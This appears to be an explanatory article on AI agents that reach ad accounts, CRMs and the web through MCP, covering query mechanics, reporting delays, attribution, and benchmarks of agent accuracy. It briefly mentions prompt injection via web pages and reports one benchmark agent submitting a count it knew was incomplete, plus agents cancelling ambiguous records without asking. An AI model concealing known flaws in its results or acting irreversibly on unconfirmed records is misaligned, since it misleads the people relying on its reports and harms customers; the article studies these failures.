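# AI agents that use the web, advertising accounts and customer records to make business decisions

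## How a model reaches the web, ad accounts and customer records

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with tools. In business use, the tools connect the model to web pages, the accounts a company uses to buy advertising, and the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, which is a database of its customers, leads and deals. An agent with these connections can look up what a campaign cost yesterday, compare the cost with the orders that followed, and in some cases change the campaign. Google, Meta and Salesforce offer official connections of this kind.

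Without such connections, a model can draw only on its training and the text in its context, which includes the instructions, the question and any documents the user has supplied. This is a closed context. Live access is the ability to query or change an outside system while working on the task. Pasting a campaign report into a chat, however long the report, leaves the context closed. If the report dates from Monday, the model cannot get Thursday's figures from it. Live access is also specific to each system, so a model with only a web search tool has live access to the web but not to the company's ad account.

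Suppose a marketing manager asks, "How did our campaigns do this week?" A model without access to the ad account may say so or, worse, make up plausible figures. It may also explain how to find the answer, leaving the manager to open the ad platform, set the dates, export a table and paste it back. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the user in this arrangement carries out steps for the model, while the model infers whatever it cannot observe and sometimes leads the work in a wrong direction for hours. Granados is an executive at WSO2, a software vendor, and has some interest in making the manual method look inefficient. The explanation is still plausible, since a model that never receives the result of a step has to guess it. With live access, the model queries the ad account and writes its answer from the figures returned.

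### The tool-call loop

Advertising platforms and CRMs have long let other software connect through an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. A language model produces only text, so it can't send an API request itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out before returning the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools and data to AI agents, and an MCP server is a program that offers a system's tools through this standard. In MCP, the application that runs the model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, is called the host, and it uses a separate component, called a client, to connect to each server.

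Google's documentation for its Ads MCP server illustrates the loop with almost the same question as the manager's. It divides the loop into five steps: the user's request, tool discovery, query execution, the return of the results to the model's context, and the answer.

The client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it takes. Google's server offers three tools. `list_accessible_customers` returns the ad accounts that the signed-in user can open, `search` fetches results, budgets and status, and `get_resource_metadata` returns the fields available for a query. The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model selects a tool based on its description and the user's words. No programmer has to write a rule linking questions about campaigns to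 `search`. The selection therefore depends heavily on descriptions written by the server's developer. The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations about its own behaviour unless they trust the server.

Next the model writes the call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. For Google's `search` tool the substance is a query in the Google Ads Query Language. The manager's question might become:

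```
SELECT campaign.name, metrics.clicks,
  metrics.cost_micros, metrics.conversions_value
FROM campaign
WHERE segments.date DURING LAST_7_DAYS
ORDER BY metrics.cost_micros DESC
```

According to Google's *Query structure*, FROM names the one kind of object to query, SELECT lists the fields to return, WHERE filters the rows and ORDER BY sorts them. This query returns one row for each campaign, with its clicks, its cost and the value of the sales that Google credits to it, starting with the most expensive campaign. Google gives costs in millionths of the account's currency, so 250,000,000 in the cost column means 250 euros in a euro account. Adding the field `segments.device` would split each campaign's row into separate rows for phones, desktop computers and other devices.

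By this point, the model has interpreted "this week" as the last seven days, though the manager may have meant the days since Monday, and "do" as clicks, cost and sales value. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the reply may not reveal them, so a manager who wants to check has to look at the query as well.

The server then runs the query with a credential, usually an access token, which lets software use an account without its password. To get a token through OAuth, the standard procedure, the user signs in with Google and agrees on a consent screen to a scope, which is the set of operations the token permits. When a company hosts Google's server for several people and turns OAuth on, every tool request runs under the identity of the person who signed in. When someone runs the server on their own computer, it can read the credentials from a file there. In both cases, software other than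 the model adds the credential to the request, so the model can request data from an account without having its password in the context.

The results come back as structured data and enter the model's context as text. The model can add up the figures, compare them or misread them, but they do not update. If an agent fetches the week's spending at nine and is still using that figure at noon, the figure does not include any changes since nine.

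Finally, the model answers or makes another tool call. Google's five steps describe a single pass, but even the manager's question may take several. A model that lacks the account number has to call `list_accessible_customers` first, and one that has no list of valid fields may call `get_resource_metadata` before querying. If a call fails because a date has the wrong format or a value is out of range, under the specification the client passes the error back to the model, which can correct the arguments and retry. Google also publishes "skills", modules of instructions that help an agent construct valid queries and diagnose changes in an account's performance. This suggests that the tool descriptions alone are not always enough for a model to write a correct query.

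A server can also interrupt the loop by requesting something it still needs, such as a missing value or the user's confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. When several calls belong together, the model has to carry the identifier that links them. In the specification's example, a server that manages a shopping basket returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to include it in each later call. The model carries account numbers and customer numbers between calls in the same way, so an agent can reason well about a budget and still make a mistake by copying the wrong identifier into a request.

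### From early tool use to MCP

Researchers connected language models to outside systems well before a standard existed. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) answered questions by issuing commands to a text-based web browser. ReAct (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page, an early form of the loop above. Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own text. OpenAI brought the idea to a wide public in 2023, with ChatGPT plugins in March and function calling in June. Function calling lets a developer describe functions in a fixed format and receive structured requests from the model to run them. Connecting models to data remained laborious because each new source needed its own custom implementation. Linking ten applications to twenty business systems could require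 two hundred separate connectors, while a shared standard would need only thirty implementations, one for each application and system. Anthropic released MCP on November 25, 2024 to replace these one-off integrations, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems.

MCP versions are named after their release dates. The current one, 2026-07-28, is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its main change is that the protocol no longer keeps a session between client and server. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can handle it, which matters to companies that run many copies at once. The Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits at release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), compared with 97 million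 the previous December (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Downloads include automated installations, so they are a poor measure of how many people or companies use MCP, but use is clearly growing. Under the schedule in Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), new versions will follow every six months, with the next due on March 30, 2027.

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. The foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers still control the standard's technical direction. The standard covers only the form of the exchange between an AI application and a server, so a server can comply fully and still return a wrong figure or offer a tool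 that does more damage than its description suggests.

### Web pages, advertising platforms and CRM records

The web is the source a company controls least. It holds competitors' prices and promotions, product reviews, news and trade gossip, and anyone can publish on it. A competitor writes its own price page and may well expect rivals to read it. Some pages contain text meant for the agent itself, an attack called prompt injection, and Meta lists web pages among the untrusted material that can contain it.

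An agent can reach the web by searching, fetching pages or operating a browser. A search tool sends a query to a search engine and returns titles, addresses and short extracts. These come from the engine's index, so an extract may show last week's price. A fetching tool downloads a page and passes its text to the model. The text is more current, but it often lacks content that loads after the page opens, and the tool does not get past a login. An agent that operates a browser receives the page as a screenshot or a list of its elements, and responds with clicks and keystrokes. This is slower, but the agent can use most of what a person can, including forms and payment buttons. If someone has left the browser signed in to an ad platform, the agent can also open the platform's ordinary dashboard, where the scope of an API token does not limit what it can do.

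Advertising platforms hold both settings and results. The advertiser's staff or its agency set the campaigns, budgets and target audiences. The platform, which sells the advertising, also calculates the results: how often it showed an ad, how many people clicked, what this cost and which sales it credits to the ad. It relies partly on reports from the advertiser's own website for the sales.

Google released its Ads MCP server on October 7, 2025. The trade publication PPC Land reported at the time that it was read-only and had two tools. The server has since gained a third tool and remains read-only. PPC Land interpreted the limit as deliberate caution, because a tool that can change budgets is far riskier than one that reports on them. But the restriction applies only to the server. Google's overview of the query language includes a sample workflow in which a program finds every paused campaign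 with more than 1,000 impressions, activates them and sends the changes back through the API. Google also offers a coding assistant that writes such scripts, so an agent that can run code with suitable credentials can change an account without using the server.

Meta's official tools go further. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server* page, updated in July 2026, an agent can use the server to pull reports, create and edit ads and campaigns, set up A/B tests and read the log of changes to the account. Meta runs the server itself, so an advertiser only has to connect an agent and sign in. An instruction that would only produce a report on the other platform can therefore change a campaign on Meta.

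A CRM stores a company's customer records, including contact details, deals and their value, call notes, complaints and sometimes order histories. Sales and service staff write much of it, and other software adds orders or newsletter sign-ups automatically. When a visitor fills in the contact form on the company's website, the entry is often added to the CRM as a new lead, along with whatever the visitor typed in the message field. The internal records an agent reads can therefore include text written by strangers.

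Salesforce, a large CRM vendor, hosts MCP servers that let an agent read, create, update and delete records. Each user signs in individually, and the agent works within that user's existing permissions, down to individual fields of a record. A company can also turn its own automated procedures into tools, so what an agent can do may differ a good deal from one company's CRM to another's.

### A retailer's advertising budget

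A retailer might advertise through one Google account and one Meta account, keep customer and order records in a CRM, and compete with shops that publish their prices online. Its marketing manager might ask an agent to move next month's budget to the campaigns that bring the best customers. Commercial products already come close to doing this. *Google Ads connector tools*, from the marketing-software company Optimizely, describes how the company's agent, Opal, reads campaigns and budgets, finds campaigns with a high conversion rate that reach only a small share of their possible audience, and drafts a recommendation for shifting funds.

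The retailer's agent would start with each campaign's budget, cost and credited sales in the two ad accounts. It could use these figures to rank campaigns by sales, but the manager asked about customers. A campaign that brought in 300 one-time buyers looks stronger in the ad account than one that brought in 100 people who now order every month. To tell the two apart, the agent has to check in the CRM what those buyers did afterwards, which works only if the CRM records where each customer came from or the agent can match the records some other way. It would then read competitors' pages, because a rival's clearance sale might explain a campaign's bad month and make it a mistake to cut that campaign's budget.

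Because no tool returns "the best customers", the agent or the manager has to decide whether the phrase means those with the largest first order, the most repeat orders or the highest profit after returns. The choice could change where the money goes. The agent can then change the Meta budgets itself through Meta's server, but it can only recommend changes to the Google account through the official server.

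A model without live access could have helped with much of this if given the right exported data. Live access adds current facts, such as this morning's spending and today's competitor prices. Current figures can still be incomplete or misleading, so the retailer needs to know when a new figure is reliable enough to justify moving money. The CRM adds private facts, such as names, purchase histories and complaints, which the model could not have learned from public text. Someone has to decide on whose authority the agent reads them, how it checks that it has the right person's record, and where the information may go next, since the agent also sends queries to outside websites. Those websites and the ad platforms have their own rules about whether an agent may use them.

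A model's mistakes can do more harm when it can act on them. When a model in a closed context recommends the wrong campaign, a person has a chance to notice before following the advice. An agent with access to Meta's editing tools can make the wrong change itself in the same run, and the ads may stay up for days before anyone looks. The retailer has to decide beforehand which changes the agent may make alone, which ones wait for the manager, and how to reverse a bad one.

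## When a live figure is a sound basis for a decision

A decision input is information, such as this morning's sales in the retailer's ad account, that the agent or a person it advises uses to make a decision. It is sound if it is current, covers the accounts and dates the user intended, measures what the decision depends on, and was calculated correctly.

An input can meet three of the conditions and still lead to a bad choice. If the manager asks at nine on Monday how Sunday's promotion did, the ad account may hold nearly all of Sunday's costs but only some of its sales, which would make a good promotion look poor. If the retailer has separate ad accounts for Germany and Austria and the agent queries only the German one, its answer about "our campaigns" leaves out Austria. If the manager wants customers who come back, a ranking by number of orders measures the wrong thing, even if every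 order is genuine.

Mistakes in calculation can be hard to see. Advertisers often judge a campaign by its return on ad spend (ROAS), which is the revenue credited to the ads divided by their cost. Suppose one campaign cost $100 and brought in $1,000, a ROAS of 10, while another cost $9,900 and brought in $19,800, a ROAS of 2. An agent that averages the two ratios reports 6.0 for the account. The correct figure is total revenue divided by total cost, which is $20,800 divided by $10,000, or about 2.1.

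A programmer can check the dates and account numbers in a query against the request and repeat the arithmetic. The third condition is harder to check because it depends on the company's goals, which the ad account does not record.

### Sales arrive later than costs

A fresh query can return an incomplete figure. According to Google's *About data freshness*, the ad platform updates clicks, cost and impressions (the number of times an ad appeared) about once an hour. Sales can take longer, depending on the attribution model, which is the rule for crediting a sale to an advertisement. If the advertiser credits the last ad the customer clicked, sales appear within about three hours. Under other models they take about 15 hours, and up to 24 if the advertiser imports them from Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website traffic. Under those other models, the time at which a day's sales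 are ready also depends on the advertiser's time zone. Sunday's sales are ready at 3 p.m. on Monday for an advertiser in San Francisco, 11 p.m. on Monday for one in London, and 8 a.m. on Tuesday for one in Tokyo.

Getting the figures through an API does not avoid the delay. Zhang (2025) asked on Google's developer forum how late API figures run, in a post titled *About Data Delay*, and the support team pointed to the same help article. Meta's figures can lag further. Meta can take up to 72 hours to credit a sale to an ad, according to *Attribution delays*, documentation from AnyTrack, a company that sells tracking software.

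Customers also add a delay, because someone who clicks an ad on Monday may not buy until Friday. Google counts that purchase under Monday, the day of the click, so Monday's ROAS keeps rising after the manager has read it. Google's *About conversion lag reporting* warns that recent ROAS can look too low for this reason. For complete data, Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* recommends a report that ends at least 30 days ago, or earlier if the advertiser credits sales to ads over a longer period. Google also removes fraudulent clicks and applies credits later.

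Suppose the retailer spends $1,000 on a new campaign on Monday, and the clicks eventually lead to 20 orders of $200, a ROAS of 4.0. By Tuesday only eight orders have arrived, so the agent reads a ROAS of 1.6. An older campaign has a complete ROAS of 3.0, so the agent moves the money there. The query was correct, and running it again an hour later would hardly have helped. A fairer comparison would use the sales each campaign had brought in by the day after the click. Google also forecasts the missing sales for some types of campaign, although this replaces an incomplete figure with an estimate.

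How current a figure has to be depends on the decision. An hourly cost figure is good enough to catch a campaign that is spending ten times its intended budget, and there is no good reason to wait 30 days to stop it. But the same hour's return on ad spend (ROAS) is a poor reason to close a campaign that launched yesterday.

Two reports on the same account and dates can also cover different sales. PPC Land's *Google Ads attribution ignores offline conversions uploaded after 7 days* lists four reasons Google's attribution reports and its ordinary campaign page can disagree, apart from the choice of attribution model. According to Relevant Audience's *Google Ads attribution ignores late offline conversions*, a post on an advertising agency's blog, one is that the attribution reports date a sale by when it happened, while the campaign page dates it by the ad. Another affects companies that upload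 shop or telephone sales from their CRM. If a sale reaches Google more than seven days after it happened, the standard columns include it but the attribution model excludes it. An agent that compares two campaigns using a figure from each report may find a difference that comes entirely from the reports.

### How accurately agents query ad accounts

*AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents answer questions of this kind. The researchers, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, began with 2,000 requests from real users of a commercial advertising platform. Human experts resolved each request with standard marketing tools, and the researchers recorded the experts' tool calls. After cleaning the data and removing duplicates, the researchers had 823 requests, from which they selected 225 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Most users ask for basic figures, so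 a simple sample of the traffic would have contained too many easy requests and exaggerated what agents can do.

In an advertising benchmark, the correct answer to "What did we spend yesterday?" changes every day, so Hu and colleagues stored the experts' tool calls instead of their answers. At test time, software reruns those calls on current data to produce a new reference answer. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judges whether the agent's answer matches and whether the agent made the necessary calls. Rerunning the calls keeps the numbers up to date, but if the expert misread the request, for example by picking the wrong period, the reference answer will be wrong every time.

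The agents had nine tools. Five retrieved the user's list of accounts, account details, ad settings, daily results and hourly results. The other four searched for background knowledge, ran calculations in Python, retrieved successful ads from other advertisers and ended the session. For each of three of the ten models, the table gives the share of tasks answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Level | Tasks | Sample request | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
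|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up a figure | 31 | Total cost across all accounts yesterday | 96.8% | 96.8% | 80.6% |
| 2. Filter or compare | 111 | Growth in cost from one week to the next | 82.9% | 77.5% | 44.1% |
| 3. Combine conditions and judge | 83 | Whether video and image ads both exceed the "excellence" threshold for clicks | 61.4% | 63.9% | 18.1% |
| All levels | 225 | | 76.9% | 75.1% | 39.6% |

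Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, but it failed almost four in ten of the hardest tasks. In the sample request at that level, the agent has to find out what click rate the platform counts as excellent, identify the account, fetch the click rates for both kinds of ad and compare each with the threshold. Repeated attempts helped some models more than others. DeepSeek-V4 answered 55.4% of the hardest tasks correctly on the first attempt and 73.5% correctly at least once in three attempts. But a manager who gets three different answers still has to work out which one is right.

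Hu and colleagues also classified the failures, sometimes giving one failure several labels. Among the 52 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed, they found 15 errors in the choice or order of tools and 15 violations of an explicit instruction, such as the requested period. They also found 10 calculation errors, 8 wrong parameters, 4 failures to keep track of a long history and 3 cases in which the model made something up. The wrong parameters included date ranges, account and campaign filters, and attribution windows. An attribution window is the period after someone clicks or sees an ad during which a sale can count towards that ad. Changing the window from seven days to thirty can add sales to a campaign even if customers did nothing different. All of these mistakes can occur without an error message, and the agent may return a plausible number for the wrong month.

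The test also removed some ambiguity that a company would face in practice. The agents had instructions to treat "last week" as the previous Monday through Sunday, and to include every account they could access when the user named none. A retailer that connects a general assistant to its ad accounts has no such rules unless someone writes them. Writing them would take a few minutes, and the agent would no longer have to guess on these points.

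Tencent's researchers used the benchmark to improve an agent already in service. Over three versions, its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, and the share of positive ratings in a user evaluation rose from 65.6% to 88.4%. Satisfaction may be higher than accuracy partly because everyday requests are easier than the benchmark's, and perhaps also because people approve of answers they have not checked. Either way, the retailer should not treat a manager's satisfaction with the agent as evidence that its figures are right.

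These scores come from one company's platform, and tools with other descriptions or data with other quirks could produce different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including its own, and had the highest first-attempt score on the hardest level. Hu and colleagues argue that comparing each answer with an explicit reference limits any bias. The easiest level has only 31 tasks, so each task is worth about three percentage points. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can do now. More fundamentally, the benchmark treats the platform's figures as correct, so even a perfect score would show only that an agent can retrieve those figures and calculate with them.

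### Company databases and their definitions

To find out which campaigns bring in returning customers, the agent also has to query the company's own data. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work on a simulated food delivery company in New York, with 81 million orders and records spread over 235 tables. The agents had to act on their findings, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or allocating bonuses. The researchers, who work at the company TextQL, built the simulation, so they could calculate what each action would have gained or lost. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than the one that led the advertising benchmark, came first of 14 and solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks.

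In one task close to the retailer's problem, the agent had to work out whether each discount offer paid off compared with the same phone notification without the coupon, with separate results for members and non-members. Only three runs produced the correct table. The hard part was deciding who counted as a member when the message went out. A member whose card fails keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays open for weeks. Twenty-four of the failed runs used the contract dates to determine membership, and seven of those had every other figure right to within a few dollars. The successful runs reconstructed membership from the billing history and checked it against orders on which a member had received a benefit.

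In another task, the agent had to cut $9.6 million from the annual budget for courier bonuses. The company paid these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the higher rates that couriers otherwise receive at busy times, but the prompt didn't say so. GPT-6 Astra used fairly sophisticated statistics to cut the bonuses that bought the fewest extra hours of work, and its plan lost $86,281. Cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses and cut those that saved the least surge pay per dollar, which saved $3.09 million out of a possible $3.12 million. When the prompt stated their purpose and that the company had withheld some at random, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100. The retailer's manager could probably benefit similarly by explaining what the advertising is supposed to achieve.

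An agent may also notice a problem and continue anyway. One task involved counting location reports from couriers' phones. The app sent a report every half hour, but the database kept only one an hour. Of 47 completed runs, 46 gave the wrong counts. GPT-6 Astra noted that its count did not show how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway. A manager who saw only the number would have had no reason to doubt it.

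The simulated database was tidier than most real ones, with no obsolete tables and no figures that contradicted each other. The consultants who helped design it said this was the main difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each setting once per task, and they say that the benchmark compares agents but does not predict how they would perform in a real company.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 questions that each require at least two databases. The researchers wrote the questions after interviewing six companies that were building data agents. They deliberately made the data messy by hiding some answers in free text and giving the same item different identifiers in different places. Mismatched identifiers also make it difficult for an agent to match customers between systems. The best agent,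 which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on the first attempt.

A model classified the wrong answers in this test and attributed 57% to faulty execution, 31% to a faulty plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. Its classifications fully matched a human reviewer's on 20 of 30 failures. In one faulty plan, the agent averaged the average ratings of books instead of the individual ratings, which is the same mistake as averaging the ROAS of two campaigns. In a case of faulty execution, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". The membership mistakes are partly consistent with this result, because those agents had found a relevant table but treated a contract date as proof of membership.

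The questions in these tests have definite answers, which many business questions lack. Ma and colleagues left out live outside APIs and questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because neither gives a stable correct answer. *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that require explanations, predictions and recommendations, based on invented company databases. In its tests, models did worse on these questions than on describing past records. A retailer that has confirmed its agent can report last month's orders therefore knows rather little about how well the agent can recommend a budget.

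### When two platforms claim the same order

Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 on each of two platforms in a month. The first platform claims 200 orders and the second 150, and every order is worth $200. The first reports $40,000 in revenue and a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 4.0, while the second reports $30,000 and 3.0. An agent that compares the two returns would move money to the first platform.

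The retailer's CRM, however, shows only 250 orders for the month. The two platforms report a total of 350, so if all the reported orders are real, both platforms must have counted at least 100 of the same ones. The $20,000 of advertising brought in at most $50,000, a combined ROAS of no more than 2.5. Adding up the platforms' reports would give 3.5.

Both platforms can count the same order without either making a mistake. A customer may click an ad on the first platform on Monday, click one on the second on Wednesday and order that evening. Each platform records a click followed by a purchase, so each can credit itself with the full order. If exactly 100 orders appear in both platforms' totals, the ranking depends on which platform gets the credit for them.

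| Credit for the 100 shared orders | First platform's ROAS | Second platform's ROAS |
|---|---|---|
| Both in full, as reported | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| All to the first | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Half to each | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| All to the second | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Giving all the shared orders to the second platform reverses the ranking, although the costs and the orders are the same in every row.

The total matters even more than the ranking. If the retailer keeps 30% of revenue as margin before advertising, the 250 orders earn a margin of $15,000, which is $5,000 less than the advertising cost. If the retailer used the platforms' combined claims of $70,000 in revenue instead, it would calculate a margin of $21,000 and a profit of $1,000. The retailer might still accept the loss if enough of the buyers return, but it would have to check later orders in the CRM to find out.

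Even if the agent writes every query correctly, it may be unable to tell which ad caused a sale. The databases record who clicked and who bought, but not what those people would have done without the ad, and some customers were going to buy anyway. Google's *About attribution models* explains that an attribution model lets the advertiser choose how much credit each ad receives. This does not show which ad caused the sale. Google currently supports the last-click model and a "data-driven" model, which divides the credit according to patterns in the account's data. If the advertiser switches between them, a campaign's ROAS can change even though customers behave as before.

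### Measuring the effect of ads with a lift test

A lift test estimates what would have happened without the advertising. As *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes it, the platform randomly divides a campaign's target audience into people who may see the ads and people who may not. Because the division is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, including how many people would have bought anyway. The difference in their orders is an estimate of what the advertising added.

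The comparison uses all orders in each group, including those from people who never noticed an ad. This also prevents double counting. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that a randomised comparison counts total sales wherever the company records them. If someone sees an ad on the first platform and then buys through the second, the order counts once, in the group that person was randomly assigned to.

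Suppose the retailer tests the first platform by spending $5,000 to show ads to half of its audience and showing none to the other half. The group with ads places 130 orders, and the group without them places 90. The platform claims 100 of the first group's orders, which would be a ROAS of 4.0. The test suggests that the ads added only 40 orders, worth $8,000, which is a ROAS of 1.6.

Chance also affects the result. With numbers this small, a rough 95% interval for the added orders runs from 11 to 69, or a ROAS of about 0.4 to 2.8. At a 30% margin, the retailer needs a ROAS of 3.3 to break even on the first order, so the test gives it a reason to cut spending. But the test could easily be too imprecise to show whether the first platform is better than the second. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many orders, which means a much larger audience or a much longer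 test.

*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* names engineering work and lost opportunities as the main costs of such experiments, and expects that advertisers won't run one for every campaign or audience. The lost opportunity is the profit on sales that the withheld ads would have brought in. For a campaign that loses money, this cost is zero or less, but the retailer can't know that beforehand. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) adds that experiments are slow and statistically noisy, especially when the effect is small. Someone has to plan the test weeks before the manager needs an answer, because an agent can't make up for a missing test with a better query.

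*Attributed, But Not Incremental* proposes a compromise in which the company uses occasional experiments to correct its daily attribution figures. In the example, the test measured 40 added orders where the platform claimed 100, so the retailer could multiply the platform's later claims by 0.4 until the next test. An agent could apply this correction every morning, but the correction would be as uncertain as the test result and would become less reliable as the ads, audience or season changed.

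An agent connected to Meta's server could also choose the wrong kind of experiment, since the server lets it set up A/B tests. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, an A/B test compares two versions of a campaign and counts only the sales that the platform credits to each. It has no group that sees no ads. The platform may also show the two versions to different kinds of people, so part of the difference in results could come from the audience. An A/B test can still help the retailer choose between two campaigns, but the winner may have added few sales or none.

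### The platforms' interest in the figures they report

Advertisers tend to spend more on ads that appear to work, so an ad platform benefits from reporting good results, and it also chooses many of the definitions behind the figures. In August 2025 a former Meta product manager, Samujjal Purkayastha, filed a complaint with a London employment tribunal about Shops ads, which promote products within Facebook and Instagram. According to PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads*, he alleged that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue for these ads but not for its standard ads. He said an internal review had found that this overstated return on ad spend (ROAS) by 17% to 19%.

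An error of that size could change the retailer's decision. At a 30% margin, a campaign with a true ROAS of 3.0 loses money, but it would appear to have a ROAS of about 3.5, which would be profitable. An agent could not detect this from the ROAS field alone. It would need to know which charges the platform includes, or compare the reported revenue with the value of the same orders in the CRM.

The available reporting does not prove the allegation. Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* reported that Meta rejected it outright and said it had full confidence in its "performance review processes". That phrase seems to refer to how Meta assesses its staff, so the statement does not settle how Meta calculated the figure. TipRanks' *Former employee accuses Meta of misleading advertisers* reported that a judge thought the case could have merit but declined to let Purkayastha keep his job until a full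 hearing, which was still to come.

Platform figures also arrive quickly and cover individual campaigns, which experiments seldom do. Google publishes its reporting delays, lets advertisers choose between attribution models, and warns that recent return on ad spend may look too low, an error that makes its own ads seem less effective. Platforms can also claim the same sale even when each follows its stated rules honestly. This is still a problem for the retailer, because even an honest platform has little reason to choose a rule that gives credit to a competitor.

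The retailer can use its own records to rely less on the platforms. It could stop the ads in randomly chosen regions and compare total orders there with those in other regions, which doesn't depend on how the platforms assign credit. Even without an experiment, an agent with access to both the ad accounts and the CRM can compare claimed orders with actual orders every week. If the platforms claim 350 orders and the company has received 250, the agent should report the discrepancy before it recommends moving any money.

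## Finding the right customer record before acting on it

An agent can compare order totals without knowing who placed each order, but many requests concern one person. Suppose a travel company's agent receives the message "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". It searches by passenger name, finds a reservation and cancels it. If two customers have that name, the agent may have cancelled the wrong customer's flight, even though it chose the right tool, wrote a valid call and got no error message.

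An agent asked to change a reservation has to infer what the database contains using only the search results and what the user says. The database may contain one matching reservation or two. If there are two, the search may return both, return one along with a total of two, or return only one. The user may give a detail that identifies the right reservation, such as the travel date, or may say something false, such as "there is only one". *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the database contents, the search results and the user's statements separately to find out what stops an agent from changing the wrong record.

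### When an agent may act on a record

Every request includes claims, whether stated or assumed. "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the name. "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" states that the folder is empty. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if it has dealt with each claim in one of three ways. It may have seen that the claim holds, for example because a search that lists every match returned one reservation. It may have asked the user, who either confirmed the claim or told the agent to go ahead anyway. Or it may tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

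Let S be the set of states the database could be in, and let σ be the states in S that fit everything the agent has observed. A claim φ is the set of states in which it is true. The agent's observations establish the claim if σ ⊆ φ, meaning that φ is true in every state still possible. They refute it if σ ∩ φ = ∅, meaning that φ is true in none of them. Otherwise the claim is open. For example, suppose the claim is that only one reservation matches a search. A result that lists one reservation but reports a total of two refutes the claim. A search that returns only the first match leaves it open, even if there is only one matching reservation.

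American agency law has a similar rule for human agents. Under a 1958 restatement of that law, quoted by Zhao and colleagues, an agent who should realise that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

The standard is strict because it ignores how unlikely a second match may be. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of the tools. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a name that two customers share, and a first-match search returns the wrong customer half the time. The strict standard then requires 2,000 questions to prevent one wrong cancellation. That may be worthwhile before cancelling a flight, but hardly before adding a note to a customer's file. If the search listed every match,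 the agent would need to ask only about the two requests in those 2,000 that involve a shared name.

### What an agent cannot know from a first-match search

Suppose one database has a single reservation for Sophia Silva, another has two, and the search returns only the first match. The agent starts with the same request and instructions in both cases. If everything it can read is also the same, it has no basis for choosing different steps until it acts or asks the user something.

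Let α₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. If the agent sees the same results in both cases, then α₁ = α₂, however capable the agent is. An agent that cancels a reservation without asking first in 95% of cases with one match also does so in 95% of cases with two. In practice the results may differ slightly, for instance in their identifiers, and then |α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of possible transcripts.

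Zhao and colleagues also prove that a check, such as a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews the call, lowers both probabilities by the same amount when the readable evidence is identical. The check can make the agent ask everyone more often, but it can't identify which customers share a name. The bound no longer applies once the agent asks a question or gets a lookup that shows the difference.

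### Listing, counting or omitting the second record

The main experiment used 16 requests across 14 domains. Each agent could search, open a record and take one irreversible action, and its system prompt stated only its role. When two records matched, they fitted the request equally well, so the agent should not have acted without asking. The researchers ran 36 earlier agents from many vendors 80 times in nearly every condition, and three of the newest models in selected conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted.

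| Matching records and search result | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, shown | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two, only the first shown | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two, first shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two, first shown with a total of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

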